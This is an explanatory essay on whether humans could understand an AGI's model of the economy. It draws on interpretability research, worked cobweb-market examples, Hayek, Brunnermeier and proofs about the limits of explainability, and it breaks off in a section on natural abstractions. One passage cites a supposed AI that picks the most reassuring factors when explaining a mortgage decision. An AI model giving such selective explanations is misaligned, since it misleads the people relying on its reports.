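# Whether humans could understand an AGI's model of the economy, and whether a causal simulation can serve as the explanation

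## What a learned model of an economy is, and what it would mean to understand one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Much of that work depends on some understanding of how economies behave, such as what happens to rents when a city grows or to jobs when a central bank raises interest rates. An AGI would probably learn a model of the economy in training, and that model might be better than the ones economists have. Whether people could understand it depends partly on how the AI works and partly on how economies work, which people do not understand well.

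### What training leaves behind

An ordinary computer program follows rules that a programmer wrote, while a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, learns from examples. It starts as a very large set of meaningless numbers, called parameters. A training algorithm runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the correct one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many adjustments, the network predicts well. Its learned model of some part of the world is all the information its parameters then contain about how that part behaves.

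No step in this procedure labels what a parameter represents. Training rewards only correct outputs, so a single parameter may contribute a little to both a forecast of wheat prices and the choice of a French verb. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei repeats a remark by Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, that people grow such systems more than they build them. Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the training algorithm, but they don't design the mechanisms that form during training.

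Interpretability researchers work backwards from a network's numbers to something a person can recognise. Early on, they found single neurons (the network's small computing units) that responded to one thing, such as a car or a wheel in a photograph. But most neurons in language models respond to many unrelated words and ideas, because a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers call this superposition. They have partly undone it with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that describe the activity of many neurons as a combination of a few cleaner patterns, or features. Amodei reports more than 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model from 2024, and thinks that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more.

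Features connect to form circuits. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" activates Austin. In a model of an economy, a researcher might one day find a feature for the interest rate, another for house prices, and a circuit that connects them. Amodei grants that even a complete list of such parts would leave a gap between having them and doing something useful with them.

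A world model is a more specific kind of model that predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and the actions that agents take in it. In an economic world model, the environment is an economy of households, firms, markets and governments. The state might include every household's savings and every firm's inventory, and the actions would be what they buy, what they make and the prices they charge this month.

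Training a model of an economy from data alone is hard. Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) point out in *Economic World Model* that video provides many consecutive frames, whereas economic data sets rarely record how households, firms and markets all responded to the same event. Effects can also take months or years to appear, and the mechanisms themselves change. They therefore built a hybrid system. They took the rules for how the economy moves from one state to the next from economic theory and tuned them to macroeconomic data, but learned household behaviour directly by training a model to imitate recorded households. The simulated and observed distributions of household consumption overlapped by 94.9%, though the changes that individual households made, especially in hours worked, were harder to predict. Much of a hybrid model like this is labelled because economists wrote that part, whereas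 a model that a general-purpose system learned by itself would have no labels.

### A market small enough to see through

Suppose interpretability researchers fully explained one part of such a model and found that the parameters dealing with some farm crop compute a rule economists already knew, such as the cobweb model. According to *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations*, a history of the idea, three economists in Italy, the Netherlands and the United States arrived at it in 1930, apparently independently.

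Growers have to decide how much to plant a season before they can sell. They look at last season's price and expect it to continue. Buyers take less when the price is high. In numbers:

```
demand in season t  =  100 − 2 × p(t)
supply in season t  =  10 + p(t−1)
```

The crop does not keep, so the price moves until buyers take the whole harvest. Setting demand equal to supply and solving for the price gives

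```
p(t) = 45 − 0.5 × p(t−1)
```

If the price starts at 40, growers bring 50 units to market the next season, but buyers will take that many only at a price of 25. The low price leads growers to bring 35 units the following season, and the price rises to 32.5. It then falls to 28.75, and after a few more seasons it has nearly settled at 30.

Now suppose that growers respond three times as strongly, so that supply is 10 + 3 × last season's price. The price rule becomes p(t) = 45 − 1.5 × p(t−1). There is still a price at which the market could rest, 18, but a market that starts near it moves away:

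| Season | Supply 10 + last price | Supply 10 + 3 × last price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 |
| 1 | 25 | 15 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 28.75 | 11.25 |
| 4 | 30.63 | 28.13 |
| 5 | 29.69 | 2.81 |
| Resting price | 30 | 18 |

The table comes from running the equations. Reading them gives more. Measure each price by its distance from the resting price, and the first rule turns into

```
p(t) − 30 = −0.5 × (p(t−1) − 30)
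```

so every season the gap changes sign and halves. The 0.5 is the slope of supply (1) divided by the slope of demand (2). With the stronger growers the ratio is 3 to 2, and the gap grows by half each season. Hommes (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, gives the general form, with demand a − d × price and supply s × expected price: the price settles only if s/d is below 1. If the slopes are equal the swings go on at the same size for ever, which completes the three cases (continuous, divergent and convergent fluctuation) that Ezekiel (1938), in *The Cobweb Theorem*, set out.

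A person with a computer and no algebra could simulate the market from a thousand different starting prices and watch it settle every time. That would be good evidence, but only about those thousand prices and those two slopes. The ratio covers all starting prices at once and shows where the behaviour changes. On one definition, understanding is this grasp of what stays fixed while other things vary. Running the simulation is still useful, because it shows that in the market with strong growers the price falls below zero in the seventh season, which no real crop price would do. Someone who had only read off the ratio could easily miss that the straight lines no longer described any market.

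### The model and the economy

A student can understand all of the cobweb model of the growers' market in an afternoon, but that doesn't show whether the model is true of any actual crop. Farm prices do move in cycles, which the model attributes to growers repeating the same forecasting mistake. The other explanation is that growers forecast as well as anyone could, and the cycles come from an accumulation of unpredictable shocks. The cobweb theory had been in print for some seventy years when The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) reported that economists had not settled which explanation was better.

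People could likewise understand an AGI's model without understanding the economy. If interpretability methods labeled every part of the model, people would know why the AI makes its forecasts. They would know why the economy behaves as it does only if the model were also correct and they could follow how its many parts work together. In a footnote, Amodei lists economies alongside snowflakes and human brain development as systems that people understand at the level of principles but not in detail. Conversely, an economist might understand a recession well without knowing how an AI system represents it.

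Whether a person needs an explanation of the AI's model or of the economy itself depends on what they are deciding. Someone deciding whether to trust the AI needs to know about its model, while a finance minister deciding on a tax mostly wants to know about the economy and cares about the model as a means to that.

### What would count as an explanation

A readable account states a model's mechanisms in words, equations or short code that a person can follow. The two lines for demand and supply are an example.

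An intervention sets a variable or a rule from outside and follows the effects. Suppose the government takes 6 from growers for each unit they sell. Growers now respond to last season's price less 6, so in the original market supply becomes 4 + p(t−1) and the price rule becomes p(t) = 48 − 0.5 × p(t−1). The price rises from 30 to 33, drops to 31.5, and eventually settles at 32. It still settles because the tax doesn't change the slopes. Buyers pay 2 more than before, and growers keep 26, which is 4 less. This assumes that growers still forecast as they did before the tax. According to the Lucas critique, people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relations fitted under one policy can fail under another.

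A causal model lets a person work out what would happen if someone set a variable from outside, as well as which variables tend to move together. A model can forecast without error and still not be causal. Suppose another crop has demand of 190 − 4p and supply of 10 + 2 × last season's price. Its price rule is 45 − 0.5 × last season's price, the same as before. A network that had learned only to forecast the next price from the current one would be right every time in both markets, but would contain nothing that distinguished them. If the government then starts buying 18 units a season for a food reserve, the price settles at 36 in the original market and 33 in the other. This difference can't be predicted from the price record, because it depends on how strongly buyers and growers respond to price, and those strengths cancel out in the price rule.

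Being readable does not make a model causal either. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) describes a model that predicted a patient's risk of dying of pneumonia and displayed the contribution of each factor as a graph. A history of asthma lowered the predicted risk. Asthma patients had in fact done better, probably because doctors treated them early and aggressively. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that if a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would lose that treatment and the prediction would no longer be true. Doctors could catch the mistake because they could read the graph, but they needed medical knowledge from outside the model to recognize that the graph showed only an association.

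A simulable model is one that a computer can run forward, both with and without interventions. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works that has not been peer reviewed, lists three requirements for a simulator beyond predicting one step ahead. Its runs must stay usable over many steps, a changed action must change the outcome in a stable and sensible direction, and the futures it generates must obey the laws of the domain (in an economy, for instance, every sale is also someone's purchase). A model can meet any one of these requirements and fail the others.

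The example of the growers shows why predicting many steps ahead is harder than predicting one. Suppose a model has the price rule exactly right but starts with a price that is off by 1. After ten seasons, the error shrinks to about a thousandth in the market that settles but grows to about 58 in the market with strong growers.

Simulatability is a different property, though it sounds similar. It is how well a person can predict a model's outputs unaided. Lipton's test is whether a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A decade later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses nearly the same test, asking whether a person can inspect the entire model at once and calculate its output. In Lipton's view, simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. A linear model with enough terms fails the test, and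 a compact neural network could do better than a deep decision tree. Weld and Bansal prefer to ask whether a person can predict how a change in an input would change the output. They note that anyone who can predict the outputs can also predict these changes, but the reverse does not hold.

The growers' market is both simulable and simulatable, since a person can run it with a pencil. A weather model is only simulable, because no meteorologist can work out its output in her head. Anyone can apply the rule "a big harvest brings the price down", so it is simulatable, but a computer can't run it until somebody supplies the numbers. Much of the disagreement over an AGI's model of the economy is about whether a causal model that is simulable but not simulatable, like the weather model, could serve as an explanation.

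### When the growers adapt

The growers so far are all alike and never learn. A real grower who lost money every other year on the same forecast would try a different one. *A Rational Route to Randomness* (Brock and Hommes, 1997) lets growers either use last season's price as a free forecast or pay a fee each season for a forecast that is exactly right. Growers drift towards whichever method earned more last season, and one number, the intensity of choice, sets how readily they switch. Demand and supply are still straight lines, and the market fits into two equations, one for the price and one for the share of growers using each method.

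These simple equations can produce complicated prices. Suppose a market's price would swing ever more widely if every grower relied on last season's price. The price still settles if growers are slow to switch forecasting methods. With the numbers Hommes uses, it stops settling at a switching intensity of about 0.77 and begins to alternate between a high and a low value. At higher intensities prices become chaotic, which means they follow no repeating pattern and a tiny difference at the start leads to a quite different path.

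We can explain the irregular price well in words. Near the resting price, the free and paid forecasts are almost the same, so few growers pay. With most growers using the free forecast, the price begins to swing, and the swings grow until the mistakes cost more than the fee. Many growers then buy the paid forecast, and the price returns to near its resting level, where the fee again seems like a waste of money. Someone who follows this explanation knows why the price is irregular, but still cannot tell what it will be in the fiftieth season without running the equations that far.

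Even the mathematical analysis of this market relies partly on simulation. Hommes reports a proof that chaotic behaviour occurs for more than a few isolated values of the intensity. Simulations suggest that the market ends up in the same chaotic pattern from almost any starting point. If growers judge a forecast by several seasons' profits instead of one, the system becomes harder to analyse on paper, and Hommes again relies mostly on simulation.

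An agent-based model is a simulation in which many separate agents follow rules and the aggregate results come from their interaction. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, 2024) gives a more exact definition, in which each agent has fixed attributes and changing variables, the economy as a whole may have further variables, and the model gives the probability of all the current values given the past ones. The paper contrasts agent-based models with equilibrium models, which economists can often solve on paper. The best-known equilibrium models in macroeconomics are dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which derive an economy from optimising agents, random shocks and markets that clear. Equilibrium models are clearer because they simplify, often by using a single representative household in place of millions of different ones. Agent-based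 models drop these simplifications, and as a result often can't be solved on paper.

A person can usually read the rules of an agent-based model one at a time. For example, a household spends a share of its income, and a firm raises its price when stocks run low. But nobody can foresee a slump just by reading the rules. *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model* (2026) lists large-scale patterns that arise from the interactions, without anyone having programmed them, among the defining traits of the approach. In the growers' market, one ratio determined the outcome. Nobody has found such a ratio for thousands of traders who each adapt to what the others did last week, though one may exist. For now, the way to find out what such a model implies is to run it.

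Running simulations has produced results that solving equations did not. In *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), simulated growers in a cobweb market learned by trial and error, with differing limits on how rationally they could act. Their prices matched experimental data much better than the textbook solution, in which every grower expects the equilibrium price, and reproduced the extra volatility that solution leaves out. *BeforeIT.jl* (2025) describes an agent-based model of a whole economy whose short-term forecasts compare well with those of DSGE and standard statistical models. *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance* (Axtell and Farmer, 2025) reviews similar work on markets, labour, development and public policy. None of this work shows that real people follow the simulated rules, since different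 rules can produce similar totals.

Like an agent-based model, an AGI's model of the economy might have consequences that no one can foresee from its rules, but nobody would have written its rules down, as people do for an agent-based model. Some people conclude that humans won't be able to understand such a model, because the economy and the network that models it are both too complex for a human mind to follow. Others expect that researchers will be able to extract an account of it that is short enough to follow and faithful enough to the model to trust. And some think that nobody needs to read the model, because a causal model that people can run and intervene on is already a sufficient explanation.

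## The view that such models will lie beyond human understanding

People who think an AGI's model of the economy will remain beyond human understanding give different reasons. Some expect it to be too big to read. Others think running it will be the only way to learn what it implies, or that economies are hard to explain in detail, no matter who models them. A few believe they have a proof. Several of these arguments, if correct, also imply limits on what the AI itself could know about the economy.

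### Too many unlabelled parts

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, John Wentworth argues that an AI's model would be no easier to understand if it were a causal diagram or a computer program instead of a neural network. His example is a diagram in which the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram seems easy to understand because its parts have labels, but the mathematics doesn't use them. With other labels, the same diagram could show how the season affects a person's exercise and bedroom temperature, how both of these affect their sleep, and how their sleep affects the next day's work. If an AI learned the diagram by itself, there would be no labels, and somebody would have to find out what each part stood for, just as with a neural network.

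In a comment on Wentworth's post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed about the labels but objected that size matters too. A program built from probabilities might need a thousand times fewer unlabelled parameters than a neural network doing the same task. The program is easier to understand if it has 5 parameters and the network has 5,000, but if it has a trillion and the network has a quadrillion, practically nobody can read either of them. At one parameter a second, a person would take almost 32,000 years to look at a trillion. Byrnes expects that a probabilistic program scaled up to AGI would have billions of unlabelled nodes and connections, all learned from data.

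Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, worries more about the connections between parts. He guesses that if a human-level AGI were optimised only for capability, translating it into readable code would produce so many interacting modules that no team could understand the result, which he describes as "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence". A thousand modules form 499,500 pairs, and any pair might interact. That many interactions would make it hard to divide up the work, which is how people usually manage large systems. Nobody understands the whole of the Unity game engine, or of GLEAMviz, a simulator of how epidemics spread, but teams maintain both. Their programmers split them into parts with few connections and named the variables, whereas ordinary training doesn't reward a network for doing either.

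But the number of parameters is a poor measure of how much there is to understand. A network with 5,000 parameters that had learned only the growers' price rule would contain a formula with two numbers, 45 and 0.5. The argument from size also assumes that the trillion numbers in an AGI can't be reduced to something much smaller. Byrnes has argued elsewhere that a program able to recognise tens of thousands of kinds of object can't be made arbitrarily short. Presumably the same is true of a model that keeps track of thousands of industries. But this only sets a lower limit on the model's length, and that limit could be well below a trillion numbers.

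### Systems that can only be run

The growers' market has a shortcut. If the price starts at 40, then

```
p(t) = 30 + 10 × (−0.5)^t
```

and anyone can work out the price in the fiftieth season without working out the forty-nine before it. A computationally irreducible system has no such shortcut. To find its state after fifty steps, one has to go through all fifty, even with perfect knowledge of the rules and the starting point. This is a different problem from the growth of small errors. The market with strong growers magnifies such errors, but it has a formula too: 18 + 2 × (−1.5)^t, starting from 20.

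*The limited upside of interpretability*, a post on an AI safety forum, uses irreducibility to argue that reading an AGI's parameters won't help much in predicting it. The post considers living systems the best comparison for large neural networks. It quotes the ecologist Beckage and colleagues, who attribute irreducibility in ecosystems to the difficulty of stating in advance which features of a niche will matter, the complexity of ecological communities, and their ability to create new situations. Economies seem to fit this description well, since nobody can list beforehand the niches that new businesses will find, firms depend on each other in complicated ways, and inventions create new markets. If an AGI and its surroundings are also irreducible, the quickest way to predict the AGI is to run it in those surroundings.

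The post cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion effort to simulate a brain from the bottom up, as a warning. Almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted the project as premature, and the post attributes its failure to irreducibility. One commenter, Beren, who had worked in neuroscience, thought that bad management and inflated goals could explain the failure equally well. He also pointed out that neural networks are much easier to study than brains. Researchers know a network's exact wiring, learning algorithm and training data. They can also read every internal value at once, change any of them precisely, and repeat the experiment on an identical copy, almost none of which neuroscientists can do with a brain.

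Other commenters accepted that an AGI's detailed behaviour might be irreducible but denied that this mattered much. Erik gave the example of the chess program AlphaZero. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Beth objected that the argument proves too much, since people are also complicated and we predict them fairly well from their goals, habits and knowledge. The author agreed with her, and said that the real difficulty was identifying someone's intentions from their brain. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar comparison but is less hopeful about networks. We explain what people do by their beliefs and desires, without any neuroscience, whereas a network's computations may have no short description that a person could follow. For a model of the economy, the obvious terms for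 describing it are prices, debts and expectations, but a network might not divide the economy up that way.

Beren also suggested that researchers might be able to read only an AGI's planner and goals, and ignore how its world model represents things like chairs. That would help someone worried about the AGI's intentions, but not an economist, who would mainly want to read the world model.

The post acknowledges that coarse models can make reliable predictions about irreducible systems. The gas laws relate temperature to pressure without following any molecule. An ecologist may be able to predict roughly which species will make up a forest, but not which tree will fill a particular gap. The post objects that such predictions are limited and often give only the direction of a change. This is still a large concession for economics, because a finance minister considering a housing subsidy mostly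 wants to know whether rents will rise and by about how much, and doesn't need to know which tenants will move.

Coarse laws work best when a system has very many parts and no single part matters much. Beren hoped for a theory of neural networks like the physics of gases. The author doubted it, because networks probably have too many parts to follow individually and too many local interactions to average out. Economies may be similar, since the spending of millions of households could average out but the failure of one very large bank would not. Another commenter objected that calling a system "irreducible" treats a matter of degree as a yes-or-no question. Coarse models predict well in chemistry and badly in ecology, and nobody knows yet which field interpretability will resemble.

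Irreducibility also limits the AGI. A commenter who defended the post argued that an AGI's own hardware could never hold a full simulation of both the AGI and its surroundings. Those surroundings include the economy, so the AGI's model can't simulate everything that households and firms do. If the economy were irreducible in every respect, the AGI couldn't forecast it either. Any correct forecasts it makes must rely on regularities that hold while many details vary, and irreducibility is no reason to think that people couldn't understand those regularities. People might still have trouble, because the AGI's model could itself be a simulation, much smaller than the economy, whose results can only be found by running it.

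### Patterns without details

Economists were arguing about the limits of prediction long before neural networks became useful. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), Friedrich Hayek borrowed the mathematician Warren Weaver's distinction between two kinds of complexity. In unorganised complexity, such as that of a gas, statistics about the parts can replace information about each one. In organised complexity, the result also depends on how the parts connect.

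In a small example, firms A, B and C each owe 10, and only A has any cash, also 10. If A owes B, B owes C, and C owes a fourth firm, D, the same 10 passes along the chain and settles every debt. If A, B and C all owe D instead, A pays and the other two default. A table of each firm's cash and total debt would be the same in both cases.

Hayek concluded that economists could make only "pattern predictions", which describe the general features of an outcome but not the particular prices or wages. He compared this to watching a ball game between evenly matched players. A spectator who knows the rules can say what kinds of moves to expect, but would need to know the state of every player's attention, heart and muscles at each moment to predict the score. Hayek accepted the same limit for his own theory that unemployment came from a mismatch between where demand was and where workers were. He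 thought the theory was true, but admitted that economists couldn't use it to work out which wages would remove the mismatch. He still regarded pattern predictions as scientific, because events could prove them false.

In the lecture, Hayek says that the main difficulty is finding out the particular facts, rather than forming theories, because the facts are spread over so many people that no "single brain" can know them all. Given the facts, he thought, a computer could easily put them into the equations and produce a prediction. He did not show that economies are too complex to understand, though people sometimes cite him as if he had. On his account, an AGI might forecast better than economists just because it had more facts, such as the daily accounts of a million firms, while using a theory that any economist could read. It would still face the limit Hayek described, because some of the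 facts that determine prices are in nobody's records.

*Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on Hayek's methodology, argues that a theory of a complex phenomenon may leave so much unspecified that nobody could derive a full explanation from it, even with all the data. This supports the view that people won't understand an AGI's model. An AI trained on enough data might fill in what the economists' theory leaves out, but it would do so with unlabelled parameters. Those parameters would then represent something about how economies work that no economist had put into words.

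Hayek had set out much of his position in an earlier essay, "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964). *Hayek’s The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, an introduction to a reprint, compares it with chaos theory, which Hayek apparently didn't know about when he finished writing in 1961. Chaos theory identifies the conditions under which a system becomes chaotic, precisely enough to test, though it doesn't forecast where a chaotic system will be on a given day. Hommes's threshold for the market where growers switch between forecasts is a prediction of this kind, so a predicted pattern can be quite exact.

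The introduction also cites Hayek's remark that statistics on a population of computers would teach us little unless we also knew the code they were running. Someone who has the code can describe the machines in terms of algorithms, and can ask better questions than someone who only measures electric currents. This suggests that understanding an AGI's model depends heavily on finding the right terms to describe it, and that a system may seem impossible to understand until someone finds them.

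Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, applies Hayek's ideas to neural networks in *On AI "Black Boxes"*. An emergent order is a system whose organisation nobody designed. Markets are the standard example, and Ball adds crystals, evolution, brains and neural networks. An AGI's model of the economy would therefore be an emergent order, like the economy itself. Such systems come from a long search for whatever works, and Ball thinks they almost always defeat attempts to explain them rationally. He quotes Stephen Wolfram, who did most to develop the idea of computational irreducibility and whose view is an objection to training networks to be simple. Wolfram thinks that if developers forced machine learning to produce only understandable systems, they would lose the irreducible processes that make it so successful.

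Ball also quotes Olah, who suspects that most of a network's features may be active so rarely that researchers could never identify them. Olah adds that rare features are less important because they are uncommon. That is little comfort in economics, where a feature active only during bank runs would be rare, but a central bank might care about it more than almost any other.

But something can be easy to describe even if nobody designed it. Salt crystals, for example, consist of sodium and chlorine alternating on a cubic grid. Ball's conclusion is also more modest than his general remarks about emergent orders. He warns regulators not to expect perfect explanations, but thinks good engineering will make networks fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable. He says sparse autoencoders have already worked better than he would have guessed two years earlier.

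### Understanding relative to a question

Markus Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, has worked out what it would mean for AI to understand an economy when people do not. He wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026) for a symposium of central bankers at Jackson Hole that August. According to his definition, an agent understands something, relative to a question, if no further correct microfoundation would change its answer. A microfoundation is a more detailed account of the parts underneath. The question must specify the quantity to find, the interventions under which the answer has to hold, and a tolerance ε within which two answers count as the same. A model M then gives understanding if

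```
| answer from M under i  −  answer from M′ under i |  ≤  ε
```

for every correct refinement M′ of the model and every intervention i in the class.

The cobweb model predicts that, with the tax of 6 on the growers, the price will be 33 in the first season and 32 in the long run. If a closer study then finds that growers foresee the effect of the tax and plant accordingly, so that the price goes straight to 32, the long-run prediction is still right but the first-season prediction is off by 1. With a tolerance of half a unit of price, someone using the cobweb model therefore understood the tax's long-run effect on the price but not its first-season effect. With a tolerance of 2, they would have understood both.

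On this definition, people can never be certain that they understand something, because a later refinement might overturn their answer. But they also don't need to know everything about it. Brunnermeier remarks that we can understand how people behave in aggregate without modelling the 80 billion neurons of each of 8 billion people. The same reasoning weakens the argument from size. If a coarse account of an AGI's model gave answers that wouldn't change when all trillion parameters were taken into account, people would understand the model for those questions without having read the parameters.

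Brunnermeier's example of coarse understanding is aspirin. It went on sale in 1899, and doctors learned its effects from clinical observation and statistics. Researchers didn't find the mechanism until 1971, and the discovery didn't change how doctors prescribed the drug. Brunnermeier counts aspirin as understood even before then, partly because its effects are stable and it doesn't adapt to the people who study it.

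The other reason is that patients could trust the scientists who tested it. Brunnermeier calls this collective understanding. Each member of a group understands part of the account, and institutions that the members can justifiably trust put the parts together. These institutions must be able to judge performance, notice when something goes wrong and impose consequences. A thousand economists could together understand an AGI's model that none of them could understand alone, unless it has parts that none of them understands. Brunnermeier cites the mathematician Terence Tao on computer-verified proofs that no mathematician can absorb. Such a proof is correct, but mathematicians don't collectively understand it.

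Understanding is asymmetric when one party understands how the other will respond, while the other's best account of the first is systematically wrong. Brunnermeier distinguishes this from the asymmetric information that economists usually study. Two bond traders may disagree about whether interest rates will rise because one has better information, but both know what a rise in interest rates is. An AI trader might base its decisions on categories that have no human equivalent, yet it could still anticipate people quite well because it learned from an enormous amount of human writing. The asymmetry requires the AI to understand the other party as well as be unreadable to it, so it doesn't arise between two AI traders that can't read each other, or when the AI is an erratic black box that understands nothing.

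Brunnermeier returns several times to a game of Go from March 2016, the second in the match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move was so strange that professional commentators took it for a mistake, but it turned out to be strong and helped AlphaGo win. For a while AlphaGo understood the position and the experts misread it, which meets the definition of asymmetric understanding. Then the commentators worked out the logic of the move and, as Brunnermeier writes, "the asymmetry dissolved".

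Go, the best-known example of asymmetric understanding, is also an example of people catching up. Brunnermeier's introduction describes AI decision rules that the other party can't interpret "even in principle" in the concepts she has. His definition requires only that nobody has a good enough translation at the time. People can also acquire new concepts. But Go is unusually easy to learn from, because its rules never change, every game has a clear result, and players can try as many variations as they like. An economist who doubts an AI's advice on taxes can't replay the year with a different tax, though researchers have tested whether people learn from programs in simpler settings.

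The AI in Brunnermeier's paper mostly participates in markets, which makes it harder to understand than a model that only describes the economy. Unlike aspirin, a trading system may respond to what scientists do while they study it. If many such systems trade with each other, he argues, their combined behaviour will be even harder to explain than that of any one of them. The economy itself would also become harder to understand, because prices would carry less information. Traders can learn from a price only if they know roughly how other people's knowledge affected it.

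Brunnermeier calls asymmetric understanding an extreme and adverse scenario, and he doesn't predict it. He describes his policy ideas as speculative and thinks the advantages of AI in finance will probably outweigh the dangers. His paper gives central banks a reason to prepare for the scenario but very little evidence about how likely it is.

### Proofs that full explanation is impossible

Some writers claim that complete understanding of advanced AI is impossible in principle. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. He imagines a network that approves mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that gave all hundred facts and all the network's weights would be useless to a person. Giving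 only the two most important facts would be easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the decision.

He supports this with a counting argument about compression. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can give every three-digit string its own shorter code. The same holds for strings of any length. If a comprehensible explanation has to be a shorter, lossless version of the model, some models have no comprehensible explanation.

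The argument holds for some strings but doesn't identify which ones. Most long strings are patternless and barely compress. The growers' prices over a thousand seasons also make a very long string, but the price rule and the starting price compress it into one line. A network that has learned to predict an economy has picked up regularities, so we can't assume that its contents are like a random string. We have to examine them to find out how far they compress.

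Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's theorem that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof. He matches decisions to statements and explanations to proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. He grants that the match may not preserve the meaning of either. But for any decision a network has made, a complete record of the calculation exists or could exist, and it consists of a finite number of simple arithmetic steps. That record is far too long for a person to use as an explanation, but this limit doesn't come from Gödel's theorem.

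*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) gives a more exact result using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes something. If an explanation is simpler than the model by more than a fixed constant, it must give a different output from the model for at least one input. This is because an explanation that agreed with the model on every input would itself be a program for computing the model, and it would be shorter than the shortest such program, which is impossible.

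The theorem guarantees that a simpler account will be wrong somewhere, but not that the error will be large or in an important place. Suppose the full model of the market with strong growers includes a rule that no price can fall below zero, and a simpler account without the rule is right for six seasons and wrong in the seventh. Somebody planning two seasons ahead loses nothing by using the simpler account. For an economic model, the unlucky case would be a simple account that works in ordinary years and fails in a crisis.

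Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They prove that four things can't all coexist: a complex environment, an AI that performs well in it, an explanation that people can interpret, and complete faithfulness of that explanation to the AI. An economy is a complex environment, and people would only want to explain a model that performs well, so they would have to give up either interpretability or complete faithfulness. Suzuki and Wang advise governments to assume that explanations of AI are never completely faithful.

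Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues most boldly that whatever makes large language models valuable must be the part that human-readable rules can't capture. A full explanation of a model would be a set of such rules that described its behaviour on every input. Those rules would amount to an expert system, the kind of AI program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down what they said as if-then rules. Expert systems turned out to be much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such set of rules exists.

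The expert systems that failed contained only the rules that specialists could put into words and engineers had time to type, so their failure doesn't show that every possible set of rules is weak. Yampolskiy himself notes that one could convert any neural network into an enormous decision tree made only of if-statements, which people could read but not understand. The tree would be exactly as capable as the network. Cheng's argument therefore works only if "human-readable" means short enough for a person to follow. In that case it shows that a full account can't be that short, but not that each valuable ability is unexplainable. A set of rules might leave some things out and still explain how the model forecasts inflation, and Cheng accepts that partial explanations have scientific and safety value.

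Cheng also argues that other AI systems can't help, because a larger system that explained the model would need explaining in turn. This would be a serious problem if people had to accept the larger system's explanation without testing it. But they could check whether the explanation predicts what the smaller model does, even without knowing how the larger system produced it.

All of these proofs are about explanations that lose no information about the model. Brunnermeier's definition of understanding requires only an answer to a stated question, within a tolerance and under a stated class of interventions. A short account could meet that standard and still be wrong about the model in many other cases. The proofs do not show whether such accounts exist for the questions people will want to ask about the economy, and no general theorem about computation seems likely to settle this.

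Yampolskiy has one argument that doesn't depend on the length of the explanation. Adults tell small children that babies grow from a seed and an egg, because the children lack the concepts for anything more accurate. He expects the gap between a superintelligence and the cleverest adult to be larger than the gap between adults and small children. If he is right, even a short account of an AGI's model might use ideas that nobody could learn. The analogy doesn't prove this, and it is weakened by the fact that adults, unlike small children, can use mathematics, computers and each other's expertise to extend what they understand. The story of Move 37 also counts somewhat against his argument, though a single move in a board game is much simpler than a theory of the economy.

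His warning about simplified explanations is more convincing. If the AI chooses which two of the hundred mortgage factors to report, it could pick the two its listeners would find most reassuring. A person who can't follow the full calculation won't see what is missing from the explanation, but they could still change the other 98 factors, one at a time and in combination, and see whether the decision changes.

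## The view that a readable account can be drawn out of them

Many people who think humans could read an AGI's model of the economy agree that it will be enormous, but they expect it to consist largely of ideas that people already have or could learn. They also think somebody will find a way to write those ideas down. Some hope to find the ideas inside ordinary neural networks, while others want to build systems that state their theories openly or explain them to people.

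### Why different minds might share concepts

The main argument for optimism is the natural abstraction hypothesis. One of its leading proponents is John Wentworth, who also doubted that a causal diagram would be any easier to read than a neural network. Most of what happens inside a thing makes no difference to anything far away from it. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to the gear's angle. Wentworth argues that the world can usually be divided into parts that have short summaries like this, that most human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide range of other minds would arrive at roughly the same ones.

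Prices are a good economic example. Suppose hail destroys 10 of the 40 units that growers usually harvest, and buyers take the remaining 30 at a price of 35 instead of 30. A baker in another country, deciding how much to buy, needs to know the price but not whether the hail ruined one large farm or a small part of every farm. A network trained to predict what bakers buy would reduce its error a lot by representing the price and hardly at all by representing each farm, so it would probably learn the same concept as the baker.

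Short summaries don't work for every question. If the baker wants to predict next year's price, it matters whether the cause was hail or a pest that will return. In the earlier example of firms that owed each other money, a useful summary would have to include who owed whom. For a whole banking system, such a summary could be very long.
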